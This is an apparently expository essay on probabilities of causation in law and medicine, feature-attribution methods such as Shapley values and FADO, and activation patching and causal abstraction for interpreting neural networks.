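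A covariate can tighten the bounds even if its value for the person is unknown. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, a treatment doubles the recovery rate from 18% to 36%, so the probability of causation lies between 0.5 and 1. The patients fall into two groups of equal size, and the treatment raises recovery from 12% to 60% in the first but lowers it from 24% to 12% in the second. Five out of six treated patients who recover come from the first group, where the probability of causation is at least 0.8. For a patient whose group is unknown, the lower bound therefore rises to 5/6 × 0.8, or about 0.67. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) also calculates bounds within groups and then combines them.

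Ignoring a covariate that affects who gets the exposure can make the bounds on the probability of causation wrong. Musio and Dawid construct a case in which the correct bounds are 0.71 and 1, but an analyst who overlooks the covariate and assumes no confounding would get 0 and 0.47. With those wrong bounds, a plaintiff who should win in court would lose.

Information about a mediator, something through which the exposure produces the outcome, is also useful. Dawid and colleagues consider a drug that affects the risk of death only by changing how many patients have some intermediate condition. The death rates are 30% with the drug and 12% without it, which alone would give bounds of 0.6 and 1. But a quarter of the treated patients who die do not have the condition, and the drug can have caused hardly any of those deaths, so the upper bound falls to 0.76.

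Most exposures also affect the outcome in ways that bypass the mediator. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Murtas, Dawid and Musio, 2016) derives an upper bound for such cases. This bound is lower than the ordinary one in one of the paper's examples (0.81 compared with 1) but higher in another (0.95 compared with 0.88), so the paper recommends calculating both and using the smaller.

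Neither kind of mediator changes the lower bound, so in court information about a mediator can help only the defendant. In an example from Musio and Dawid that also includes a covariate, accounting for the mediator lowers the upper bound from 0.53 to 0.21, which rules out the possibility that the exposure was more likely than not the cause.

### Combining a trial with ordinary records

Tian and Pearl show that a trial and observational records can together settle a case that neither would settle alone. Mr A chose to take a drug and died, and someone sues the manufacturer. Tian and Pearl invent these figures for deaths per 1,000 patients:

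| Source | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 16 | 14 |
| Patients who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

The trial results favour the manufacturer, because the drug barely raised the death rate. On the trial alone, the lower bound on the probability of causation is only 0.125 for a randomly chosen patient. The trial also shows that 14 in every 1,000 patients would die without the drug. In the records, half the patients avoided the drug, and 28 in 1,000 of them died, which is 14 per 1,000 of all patients. These deaths account for every death that would happen without the drug. Nobody who chose the drug would therefore have died without it, so the drug must have caused Mr A's death.

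When both kinds of data are available, the lower bound is

(P(Y = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)) / P(X = 1, Y = 1),

or 0 if that is negative. P(Y₀ = 1) comes from the trial's untreated group and the other two probabilities come from the records. For Mr A this is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1.

Dey and Mockus (2018), in *A Matching Based Theoretical Framework for Estimating Probability of Causation*, object that such results are extremely sensitive to small errors when the outcome is rare. They are right about this example. If 15 untreated patients per 1,000 had died in the trial instead of 14, the lower bound would fall from 1 to 0 and the upper bound would still be 1, so the bounds would no longer narrow the probability at all. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the figures, and they set sampling error aside. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) examines how much data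 an analyst needs to estimate such bounds.

Mr B has avoided the drug, survived, and now wonders whether to start taking it. The probability of sufficiency, calculated from the same figures, puts his risk between 0.2% and 3.1%. It takes account of his choice and his survival, which are both evidence of how he would respond to the drug. Because they are, neither the 2 in 1,000 from the records nor the 16 in 1,000 from the trial is his risk.

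### More likely than not

The civil courts' standard of "more likely than not" corresponds to a probability of causation above 0.5. Without confounding, a risk ratio above 2 guarantees this, because the probability of causation is at least 1 − 1/(risk ratio). Tian and Pearl report that courts have often used a risk ratio above 2 as the criterion for legal responsibility.

A risk ratio below 2 puts the lower bound on the probability of causation below 0.5, but the true probability may still exceed 0.5. Glymour (2013), in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, uses data on children in southern Utah and fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. There were 30 leukaemia deaths in 691,300 person-years of high exposure and 16 in 590,100 person-years of low exposure, a risk ratio of 1.6. The standard legal formula gives a probability of about 0.38 that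 high exposure caused a highly exposed child's death from leukaemia.

Glymour derives the formula from a model in which the exposure can only promote the disease. This assumption is plausible for radiation and leukaemia, but without it 0.38 would be only a minimum. The formula gives the probability that the exposure alone caused the death, so it excludes cases in which the radiation and something else were each enough to cause a child's leukaemia. A court that wanted to hold someone responsible in such cases would need a different test.

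Dawid and colleagues end their 2017 paper by sympathising with a judge who learns that the probability of causation lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The judge could rule against the plaintiff, who bears the burden of proof and has not shown that the probability exceeds 0.5. But the plaintiff would then lose for lacking evidence that even a perfect randomised trial might not supply.

Lawyers and statisticians also dispute whether group data can apply to one person. In their earlier paper, Dawid and colleagues say this requires that the exposed and unexposed people in the study be comparable with each other, and that the individual be comparable with them. The individual's decision to take the exposure must also reveal nothing more about how they would respond. If Ann takes aspirin only for severe headaches, an onlooker who sees her take one learns that she was less likely to recover than the people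 in the trial, with or without it. Ann already knows how bad her headache is, so she may be able to use the trial's figures when the onlooker cannot.

Real litigation rarely meets these conditions. Dawid and colleagues discuss benfluorex, a diabetes drug that France withdrew after researchers linked it to heart-valve disease. A study of more than a million diabetic patients found a risk ratio of 3.1 for its users. If all the conditions held, the probability of causation for a patient who took the drug and fell ill would be at least 0.68. But the study made only crude adjustments for other differences between the patients.

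A second study compared 27 people who had the disease with 54 who did not. Because the researchers chose how many sick people to include, the study could not measure the risk of falling ill, but it could provide an odds ratio, which is close to the risk ratio when a disease is rare. Dawid and colleagues advise judges to be doubly wary of such evidence. This seems right, since a plaintiff's case could depend on a figure the study did not measure directly.

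Dey and Mockus try to estimate a single value instead of a range. For each exposed person who had the outcome, they find the most similar unexposed person and check whether that person had it too. The estimated probability of causation is the fraction of these matches who did not have it. This works if the records include whatever determines how people respond. Otherwise it gives about 0.5 for both populations in the drug example, where the correct answers are 0 and 1. Dawid and colleagues find a similar problem with Bayesian estimates, which can depend heavily on assumptions about how Y₀ and Y₁ are related, however much data there is.

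### Doses, degrees and several causes

The bounds so far treat exposure and outcome as yes-or-no, but in Juanita's case a court might compare the 80 mg of Lipitor she took with 40 mg or with none. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives bounds that an analyst can calculate directly when the exposure and the outcome can each take many values. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove that bounds of this kind are sharp, so no further analysis of the same data could narrow them. Shu, Lei and Li (2026), in *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, narrow them by using covariates and mediators, as Dawid and colleagues did for yes-or-no cases. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* covers cases where the analyst knows only part of the causal structure.

 

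That framework, published in 2026, also extends beyond yes-or-no variables.

Outcomes can also differ in degree. *Probabilities of causation and post-infection outcomes* (2025) considers illnesses that can follow an infection. Without the exposure, a severely ill patient might have had a mild infection or none, and the probability of necessity depends on how likely each alternative is. The paper concludes that data cannot determine such probabilities without strong assumptions. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) extends the theory to continuous outcomes. It also describes recent work that obtains exact values for ordered outcomes by assuming a form of monotonicity. Exact values still depend on assumptions about individuals that data cannot fully check.

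When there are several separate causes, rather than several possible doses of one, each has its own probability of causation, and these probabilities need not add up to 1. Dawid and colleagues describe Ted, who smoked for 20 years, lived beside a polluted road and developed lung cancer. If removing either one alone, the smoking or the pollution, would have prevented his cancer, both probabilities are 1. The probabilities therefore don't show how to split Ted's damages between a tobacco company and whoever polluted the air.

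### Necessity and sufficiency in explainable AI

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same two words for different quantities. The method starts with a program, a set of cases to run it on (the "context") and a list of factors, such as "the applicant has high debt". A factor's sufficiency for an output is the proportion of cases with the factor that get that output. Its necessity is the proportion of cases with that output that have the factor.

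The garden example shows how far this departs from Pearl's definitions. If the equation for wet grass is the program and ordinary nights are the context, the sprinkler's sufficiency is 1 and its necessity is 0.68. This necessity equals the probability in the neighbour's diagnosis, whereas Pearl's definition gives 0.8.

Their algorithm, LENS, searches for short explanations that are nearly always enough for the output:

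1. It draws a sample of cases from the context and estimates each factor's sufficiency.
2. It goes through the factors in the user's order of preference, which might put those with the fewest conditions first.
3. It keeps a factor if its sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold and no preferred version of the same explanation has already qualified.
4. It reports how many of the cases with the output the chosen factors cover together.

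For the garden, LENS would return "sprinkler" and "rain", which together cover every wet morning. This is better than a counterfactual explanation that mentions only the nearest change. A higher threshold makes each explanation more reliable but can leave more cases unexplained.

The context determines what the results mean. If it consists of real applicants, a factor may look sufficient only because it tends to accompany whatever the program actually uses. If an engineer creates the cases by changing only some of one applicant's inputs, the results describe the program's causal behaviour. Watson and colleagues allow both, and also let users include cases generated by interventions in a causal model.

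In *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021), Galhotra and colleagues present LEWIS, which follows the counterfactual definitions. It can explain a lender's decisions about one applicant, a subgroup or all applicants, and recommend actions that could change a decision. Watson and colleagues report that its developers derived bounds for several inputs at once and a way to calculate exact values when the causal graph allows it.

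They also report that the LEWIS paper calls non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency "incorrect and misleading", which they find odd. Each view is right for some questions. Proportions are enough for an auditor who wants to know what most refused applicants have in common, but they could mislead an applicant who asks whether her debt caused her refusal, because she needs a counterfactual.

### When one rerun is enough

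For many questions about a program, an engineer can find the probability of causation by changing one input and running the program again. If the program always gives the same output for the same inputs, the probability is 1 when the output changes and 0 when it stays the same. The difficulty with the two populations disappears, because the engineer can observe the same case both ways.

The uncertainty returns when one input affects another. Suppose a lender's program refuses everyone with low savings. Among applicants who recently lost a job, 90% have low savings, compared with 30% of other applicants, and there is no confounding. The program refuses a woman who lost her job and has low savings. Rerunning it once with higher savings proves that her low savings caused the refusal. Whether losing her job also caused it depends on whether her savings would have been low anyway. The probability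 that the job loss caused the refusal is between 0.67 and 0.78, as it was for the solvent, and studying the program further would not narrow that range.

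## Dividing an output among a model's inputs

Rerunning a program with one input changed shows whether the output depended on that input, but not how much each of several inputs contributed. Feature attribution methods assign each input a number for its share of the output. Many use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

### The Shapley value

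The calculation starts from the program's average output over all cases. The inputs then take their actual values one at a time, and the expected output changes at each step until it reaches the actual output. An input's contribution in that order is the change in expected output when it takes its actual value, and its Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

Let n be the number of inputs, and let v(S) be the expected output when only the inputs in the set S, called a coalition, have their actual values. The Shapley value of input i is

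φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every coalition S that leaves out i. The factor in the first brackets is the proportion of orders in which the members of S, and no other inputs, come before i. With two inputs there are only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, list four properties that make this rule attractive, and no other rule has all four. The values add up to the difference between the output and the average output, whereas degrees of responsibility need not add up to any fixed total. An input that never changes v gets 0. Two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal values. If a program's output is a weighted sum of other programs' outputs, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

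### Inputs left out of a coalition

To calculate v(S), an analyst has to decide what to do with the inputs outside S, since most programs cannot run with blanks. There are three main choices:

- Marginal values. Draw the missing inputs from their overall distribution, ignoring the known ones.
- Conditional values. Draw them from cases that share the known inputs.
- Causal values. Set the known features by intervention and let the missing ones respond as a causal model says they would.

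Many papers call marginal values "interventional", because they describe what happens when someone sets some of a program's inputs and leaves the others alone.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that shows how much the choice matters. A program takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁, ignoring x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and each is 1 half the time. How much does each input contribute to the output when both are 1?

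The average output is 0.5 and the actual output is 1, so the two Shapley values must add up to 0.5. Knowing that x₁ is 1 determines the output, so v({1}) = 1 under every method. The methods give different values for v({2}), the expected output when only x₂ is known.

With marginal values, x₁ is 1 only half the time, so v({2}) = 0.5. Then x₁ gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. With conditional values, x₁ must be 1 when x₂ is 1, so v({2}) = 1. Whichever input comes first gets the whole 0.5, so each gets 0.25 on average.

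Causal values depend on why the two features match. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ does not change x₁, so the causal values equal the marginal values. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ 1, so the causal values equal the conditional values.

| Values for x₁ and x₂ | x₁ causes x₂ | x₂ causes x₁ | Something else causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
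| Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Causal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 |

Janzing and colleagues explain why the conditional method gives x₂ a nonzero Shapley value even though the program never uses it. Shapley values are guaranteed to be 0 only for inputs that don't change v, and under the conditional method x₂ changes v because it carries information about x₁.

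Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular in XAI, in 2017. They defined its values conditionally but computed marginal values as an approximation, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal values are the correct ones, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional values more accurately made it worse.

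### Changing an input or changing the world

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers that someone enters into a program. Changing a number on a loan application does not change the applicant, or any other number on the form. The only causal fact an analyst needs is that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. On this view, marginal values are causally correct.

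Heskes and colleagues choose not to separate the two. They want to know how a real feature affects the output, both directly and through other features. They object that marginal values capture only direct effects and so leave out root causes, such as a genetic marker that acts through a patient's other characteristics.

The applicant who scored 70 has an income of 40 and savings of 15, compared with averages of 50 and 25. The average score is 100, so the values assigned to her income and savings must add up to −30. The marginal values are −10 for income and −20 for savings, which are the effects of each shortfall in the formula score = I + 2S.

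For the causal values, setting her income to 40 also lowers expected savings to 20, which gives an expected score of 80. Setting savings to 15 leaves the average income at 50, which also gives 80. Whichever is set first contributes −20 and the other −10, so income and savings each get an average of −15. The method of Heskes and colleagues can also split the income figure into a direct effect of −10 and an indirect effect, through savings, of −5.

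Frye and colleagues had proposed a different way to use causal knowledge. Their method, asymmetric Shapley values, counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Income comes first here, so it gets −20 and savings get −10. The −10 is the effect of the applicant's U of −5, the part of her savings that her income does not explain.

| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −10 | −20 |
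| Causal | −15 | −15 |
| Asymmetric | −20 | −10 |

Heskes and colleagues think the choice between the last two may depend on context, since people often blame the root cause in a chain of events. But they point out that asymmetric values can change for no good reason. Suppose a program outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets 0.25. If the analyst declares that x₁ comes before x₂, although neither affects the other, the asymmetric values become 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

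The two groups disagree mostly about which question to ask. Marginal values describe how the entries on this form produced the score, while causal values describe how the applicant's circumstances, and everything that followed from them, affected it. The predicted scores of 85 and 100 when her income rose to 55 differed for the same reason.

Suppose x₂ in the two-feature example records ethnicity, and x₁ is a postcode that depends on it. An auditor checking whether the program reads ethnicity needs the marginal value, which is correctly 0. A regulator asking whether ethnicity influences the decisions needs the causal value, which is 0.25. The conditional value is also 0.25, but it would be the same if ethnicity and postcode merely had a common cause, so it is a poor guide to either question.

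Causal values require knowledge that an analyst may not have. Heskes and colleagues reduce this burden by accepting a partial order, in which the analyst sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in order. In the slides *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, Bucur applies the method to bicycle rentals, with the long-term trend first, the time of year second and the weather last. The analyst still has to specify whether the features within each group are related through a common cause or by influencing one another.

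Even this partial order can improve the explanation. In a simplified model where only temperature directly affects rentals, marginal values give the same explanation for a 13°C day in autumn and a 13°C day in winter. Causal values also reflect that 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

Bucur describes a study of COVID-19 and social disadvantage that tried three plausible partial orders. A conclusion that holds under all three depends less on any one of them. Other researchers have inferred the causal graph with an algorithm before calculating the values, which replaces an expert's assumptions with the algorithm's. Work on causal variants continues with *cc-Shapley* (2026).

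### Counterfactual Shapley values

Causal Shapley values use interventions, but they don't use everything the facts reveal about an individual case. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) proposes a version that keeps the case's background factors, as in abduction, action and prediction.

The division starts with the natural total effect of a set of features. To calculate it, an analyst takes the actual case, replaces those features with their values from a randomly chosen case, and works out the new outcome with the rest of the background unchanged. The effect is the actual outcome minus the average of these new outcomes. Because the comparison is with a random case, an unusual feature counts for more than a common one.

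The garden example shows why the method has to change several features at once. Suppose the sprinkler ran and it rained. Replacing either alone leaves the grass wet, so each has a natural total effect of 0. Replacing both with values from a random night leaves the grass wet with probability 0.44, so their joint effect is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56.

A feature's generalized direct effect is the amount it adds to the natural total effect when it joins a set of other features. Its counterfactual Shapley value is the average of this amount over all orders in which the features can be added. The sprinkler and the rain each get a value of 0.28, so both receive credit even though neither is a but-for cause.

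To see how these values differ from causal ones, suppose half of the people in photographs are smiling. Half of all people open their mouths when they smile, and nobody opens their mouth without smiling. A program outputs 1 if the mouth is open and 0 if it is closed. A woman smiled with her mouth closed, so the program output 0. How did smiling affect that output?

The average output is 0.25, and making everyone smile would raise it to 0.5. Smiling therefore adds 0.25 when it comes first and nothing when it comes after the closed mouth. The average of these, 0.125, is its causal Shapley value. But her photograph shows that her mouth stays closed when she smiles, so smiling made no difference to her output and its counterfactual Shapley value is 0.

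Lee and colleagues judge attribution methods by three requirements:

- Causal admissibility. A feature gets 0 if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any case consistent with what the analyst observed, whatever the other features were.
- Explanatory power. A feature gets a nonzero value whenever any admissible method would give it one.
- Normality. If a feature's effect is the same in two models, it gets a higher value in the model where its positive contribution is more abnormal.

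They claim to meet all three, but their theorem proves only a weak form of explanatory power, which allows exceptions in rare causal models. Such exceptions are easy to find in the lender's model. If an applicant earns exactly the average of 50, the effects of higher and lower incomes cancel out and her income gets 0, although a different income would have changed her score.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two classifiers to recognise digits, one from coloured images and the other from greyscale versions of them. Colour was a strong clue to the digit in the coloured training images, except that every zero was white.

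Conditional Shapley values were identical for the two classifiers, so they did not show which one used colour. Interventional values correctly gave colour no credit in the greyscale classifier, but they gave it credit in the other classifier even for white zeros. Counterfactual values distinguished the classifiers, and for white zeros the range of possible values always included 0.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two classifiers to detect open mouths in celebrity photographs, one on ordinary data and the other on data reweighted so that smiling no longer predicted an open mouth. They compared the classifiers on 20 photographs from each combination of smiling and mouth position. Counterfactual values distinguished the classifiers where the researchers expected a difference, while the other two methods generally did not.

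These results support the method, but the researchers compared the values with what they expected from their own causal diagrams, and they chose examples where the facts of the case matter. They also acknowledge that the values are hard to compute and that data may not determine them exactly. In that case an analyst gets a range, as with the probability of causation. This is why the digits have ranges.

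### Estimating effects on the real outcome

All the Shapley values above can explain a program's output. A scientist is often more interested in what affects the outcome that the program predicts, such as whether a treatment lowers blood pressure. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) estimates such effects from a table of data, without first training a predictor. For each feature, it estimates the average change in the outcome from raising that feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, divided by the outcome's standard deviation.

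FADO is a neural network that learned this task from synthetic data. The researchers generated random structural causal models from 11 families, simulated a table from each, and calculated the true effect of every feature. They trained the network to predict the effects from the table alone. Given a new table, it estimates all the effects at once.

Five small causal models show when SHAP scores diverge from causal effects. The figures below are averages over 50 versions of each model. SHAP scores are on a different scale from the effects, so it only matters whether the scores are close to zero.

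| Causal model | Feature | True effect | FADO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes Y | X₁ | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Z causes both X₁ and Y | X₁ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| X₁ causes X₂, which causes Y | X₁ | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| X₁ causes X₂, which causes Y | X₂ | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Y causes X₁ | X₁ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| X₁ and Y both cause C | C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

SHAP scores and the true effects broadly agree in the first two models. In the third, X₁ gets a very low SHAP score because it adds almost nothing to a prediction that already uses X₂. In the last two, SHAP gives high scores to features that are effects of the outcome, Y. Changing those features would not change Y, but they are good evidence about it, just as wet grass is good evidence that the sprinkler ran.

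FADO correctly identifies which features have effects, but it underestimates how large the effects are. In tests on eight kinds of synthetic data, with 500 new causal models of each kind, its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.79 to 0.98, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP. SHAP's lower correlations are not much of a criticism of it, because it is not designed to estimate these effects.

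Flaxman and colleagues also compared FADO with methods that were given the true causal model. On three of five families of models, it did slightly better than do-Shapley, which attributes the real outcome using interventions. On the two families with hidden common causes it did worse, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.91, compared with 0.94 and 0.98 for do-Shapley. When there is a hidden cause, several causal models can fit the same table, and FADO averages over those models, weighting each by how common it was in its training data.

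Results on less familiar data were weaker. The correlation fell to between 0.48 and 0.70 on datasets that combined real features, from sources such as housing records, with simulated outcomes. On 124 real randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect correlated at 0.85 with the trial results. CausalPFN, which is designed to estimate the effect of a known treatment, reached 0.96.

FADO failed one test that its developers set. They took data from an experiment in which a shop randomly emailed some customers, and added a column equal to the outcome, a visit to the website, plus noise. This column could not affect visits, but FADO estimated its effect at 1.03. It estimated the effect of the email at −0.01, compared with 0.22 in the experiment. SHAP also ranked the added column first.

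In a test on a physical device with controllable lights, FADO gave its largest estimate, 0.92, to an infrared sensor that had no effect on the outcome. The paper's text criticises SHAP for ranking this sensor first, but its table lists SHAP scores of 0.14 for the sensor and 0.69 for the blue light. FADO's estimates varied most for the sensors it got wrong, which gave some warning of the errors. However, its intervals were too narrow across five kinds of synthetic data, where they should have contained the true effect 95% of the time but did so between 39% and 82% of the time.

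Even a perfect version of FADO would estimate effects averaged over a population, so it could suggest that Lipitor raises the risk of diabetes, but it could not show that Lipitor caused Juanita's diabetes.

### Do attributions track predictions?

If an attribution explains a prediction, a change that affects one should usually affect the other. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues tested this in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2023), using 30,000 small image classifiers that other researchers had trained with different settings, such as different optimisers. They used four saliency methods, which highlight influential pixels, but did not test Shapley values.

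For each image, they measured how much a setting changed the prediction and how much it changed the explanation, then calculated the correlation between the two. The ideal was an "explanation" that repeats the prediction, which always has a correlation of 1. None of the four methods came close to that. For two of them, including Integrated Gradients, the correlation was higher in more accurate classifiers but still moderate.

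The researchers then shuffled the predictions and recomputed the explanations to estimate how much of a setting's influence on the explanation passed through the prediction. The gap between the saliency methods and the ideal widened as the classifiers became more accurate. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence did not pass through the prediction. Grad-CAM had arguably passed an earlier check that compared explanations of trained and untrained networks, so passing one such check is weak evidence that a method is reliable.

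The ideal is open to question, though. A program that outputs x₁ and one that outputs x₂ make identical predictions whenever the two inputs match, but they work differently and should have different explanations. An explanation that depended only on the prediction could not distinguish them. Some of the influence that bypasses the prediction may therefore reflect real differences between classifiers. The networks had only three layers and fewer than 5,000 parameters, and Karimi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the settings they tested.

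The later coloured-digit experiment avoids this difficulty and includes Shapley values. Lee and colleagues knew that one classifier could not use colour, so they could check whether each method detected this difference in how the classifiers worked.

Comparing several methods on the same prediction is less informative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. Some of that disagreement may be error, but methods that measure different things should give different results, as they did for x₂.

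### When a score identifies a cause

Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to five choices: how a method represents missing inputs, what it compares the case with, the path it follows between the two, how it alters inputs, and what quantity it passes back through a network. They conclude that most attribution methods, including all those based on gradients, compute associations. In their view, the results are causal only under assumptions about the data that papers rarely state.

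This claim is right about causes in the world but too strong about causes of an output. Integrated Gradients, for example, moves the inputs in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how the output responds to each. For the loan applicant, with the average applicant as the baseline, it gives −10 for income and −20 for savings. These are the effects of the entries on the score, and they match the marginal Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey themselves call the marginal method a "hard intervention".

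| Method | What it requires | What a nonzero score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | The program and the joint distribution of its inputs | The input carries information about the output, which the program may not get from that input |
| Marginal Shapley, Integrated Gradients | The program and a comparison case or population | The program responds to the input |
| Causal Shapley | The program and a causal order of the features | Changing the real feature would affect the program's output in some circumstances |
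| Counterfactual Shapley | A causal model, or assumptions that give a range | The same, allowing for what the facts reveal about this case |
| FADO | A table of data like its training data | Changing the feature would probably change the real outcome on average |

Even when a score describes the program correctly, it may not identify what caused a particular output. Consider again the rule

refused = missing document OR (high debt AND unstable income),

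and the applicant with a missing document, high debt and a stable income. Suppose each of the three problems affects half of all applicants, independently. The average refusal rate is 0.625, and the Shapley values are about 0.42 for the missing document, 0.04 for the high debt and −0.08 for the stable income. All the Shapley methods in the table give these figures, because the inputs are independent.

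Her debt gets a positive value because high debt leads to refusal for applicants with unstable incomes. But her income was stable, so her debt did not contribute to her refusal, and a lender would be wrong to conclude from the 0.04 that it was a minor cause.

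## Replaying a recorded run with one part changed

An engineer can repeat a program's run with one part changed, which nobody can do with Juanita's three years on Lipitor. The examples so far involved changing a program's inputs, but the engineer can also change something inside the run, such as a number that a neural network computes halfway through or one action in an AI agent's fifty-step task.

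Neural networks are easier to replay than agents because the same input leads to the same scores every time. Agents choose their words partly at random and use websites and databases that may have changed since the first run, so a second run can turn out differently even if nobody alters any part of the recording.

### Copying a value from one run to another

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a series of layers and gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. The numbers its components produce along the way are called activations. Activation patching means copying an activation from one run into another to see how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

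1. Clean run. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
2. Corrupted run. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the output.
3. Patched run. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation, at a chosen layer and position in the text, with the saved one. Let everything after it respond as usual.
4. Compare the three outputs, then repeat the third run for other layers and positions.

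A convenient measure of the output is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose this difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The patch has restored

(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

of the gap between the two runs. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses a measure of this kind, which is 1 when the model behaves as in the clean run and 0 when it behaves as in the corrupted run. It can also fall outside that range. A patched difference of 4 would give 5/4.

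Unlike Shapley values, restored shares do not divide up the output. Each layer builds on the ones before, so an activation in the next layer might also restore 3/4 by itself. A patch can even produce a positive share without carrying any information about Paris. If it damages the network until "Paris" and "Rome" score the same, the difference rises from −1 to 0 and the restored share is 1/4. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore advise checking the score of each answer separately.

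Researchers still prefer the difference in logits to the probability of the right answer. Adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability, so the same component can look trivial or decisive. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) examined how GPT-2 XL recalls facts and found that the end of the subject's name looked more important when measured by probability than by logits.

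The result also depends on the second prompt, much as the verdict on Juanita's 80 mg depends on whether the alternative is 40 mg or none. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "The Colosseum is in" with three alternatives. Changing the landmark to the Louvre locates the components that process the landmark. Translating the prompt into Italian locates those that detect the language, and asking for the country instead of the city locates those that select which fact to recall. Patching cannot detect a component that responds the same way to both prompts, even if the model could not answer without it.

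### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Copying an activation's clean value into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour when the rest of the input is corrupted. Copying its corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour. Here, "sufficient" and "necessary" describe the results of an experiment on one pair of prompts, not the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency.

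Suppose that a network's right answer is overdetermined, meaning that two components, A and B, can each produce it without the other. Restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, so both pass the test of sufficiency. Knocking either one out of the clean run leaves the answer unchanged, because the other still works, so both fail the test of necessity. If the answer instead requires A and B together, both fail the test of sufficiency and pass the test of necessity.

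| How the components combine | Restore one in the corrupted run | Knock one out of the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | The answer returns | The answer survives |
| A AND B | The answer does not return | The answer disappears |

An engineer who runs only one of the tests can therefore miss components that matter. When components A and B work together, a patch that restores A may leave the output unchanged because B is still corrupted. *PatchLens* says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was somewhere else, but that does not follow in this case. Knocking out A and B together would expose the redundant pair, but a network with 144 components has 10,296 possible pairs and far more groups of three or more.

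Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Knocking out the component, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour. But when each part is restored on its own, only the neuron brings "Prize" back, because its value from the clean run already reflects both words. A late activation can therefore pass the test of sufficiency because it carries the result of earlier computation.

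Real networks also contain backups. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a model should answer "Mary". Particular attention heads (components that move information between words) supply the name. When researchers disable one of these heads, another that normally does little makes up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so disabling a component would reveal only about 30% of its contribution.

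This resembles preemption, with the backup head in Billy's place. Just as Halpern and Pearl held "Billy hits" fixed, an engineer can freeze the backup head at its value from the original run, then disable the main head. Path patching is a general method of this kind, in which a change directly affects only one chosen component.

### Does a simpler causal model describe the network?

Patching can show where a network holds information without showing how the network uses it. Karimi's theorems left a similar gap, since an engineer with a network's weights has its full causal model but cannot understand it. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose this theory as the foundation of mechanistic interpretability and use it to describe activation patching and many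 related methods in the same terms.

The researcher proposes a simple model and says which of the network's activations correspond to each of its variables. She then intervenes on a variable in the simple model and on the matching activations in the network, and checks whether the outputs agree. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might compute a + b first, then add c, or compute b + c first, then add a. Both orders give the right total for every input, so she can't distinguish them by testing ordinary inputs and outputs.

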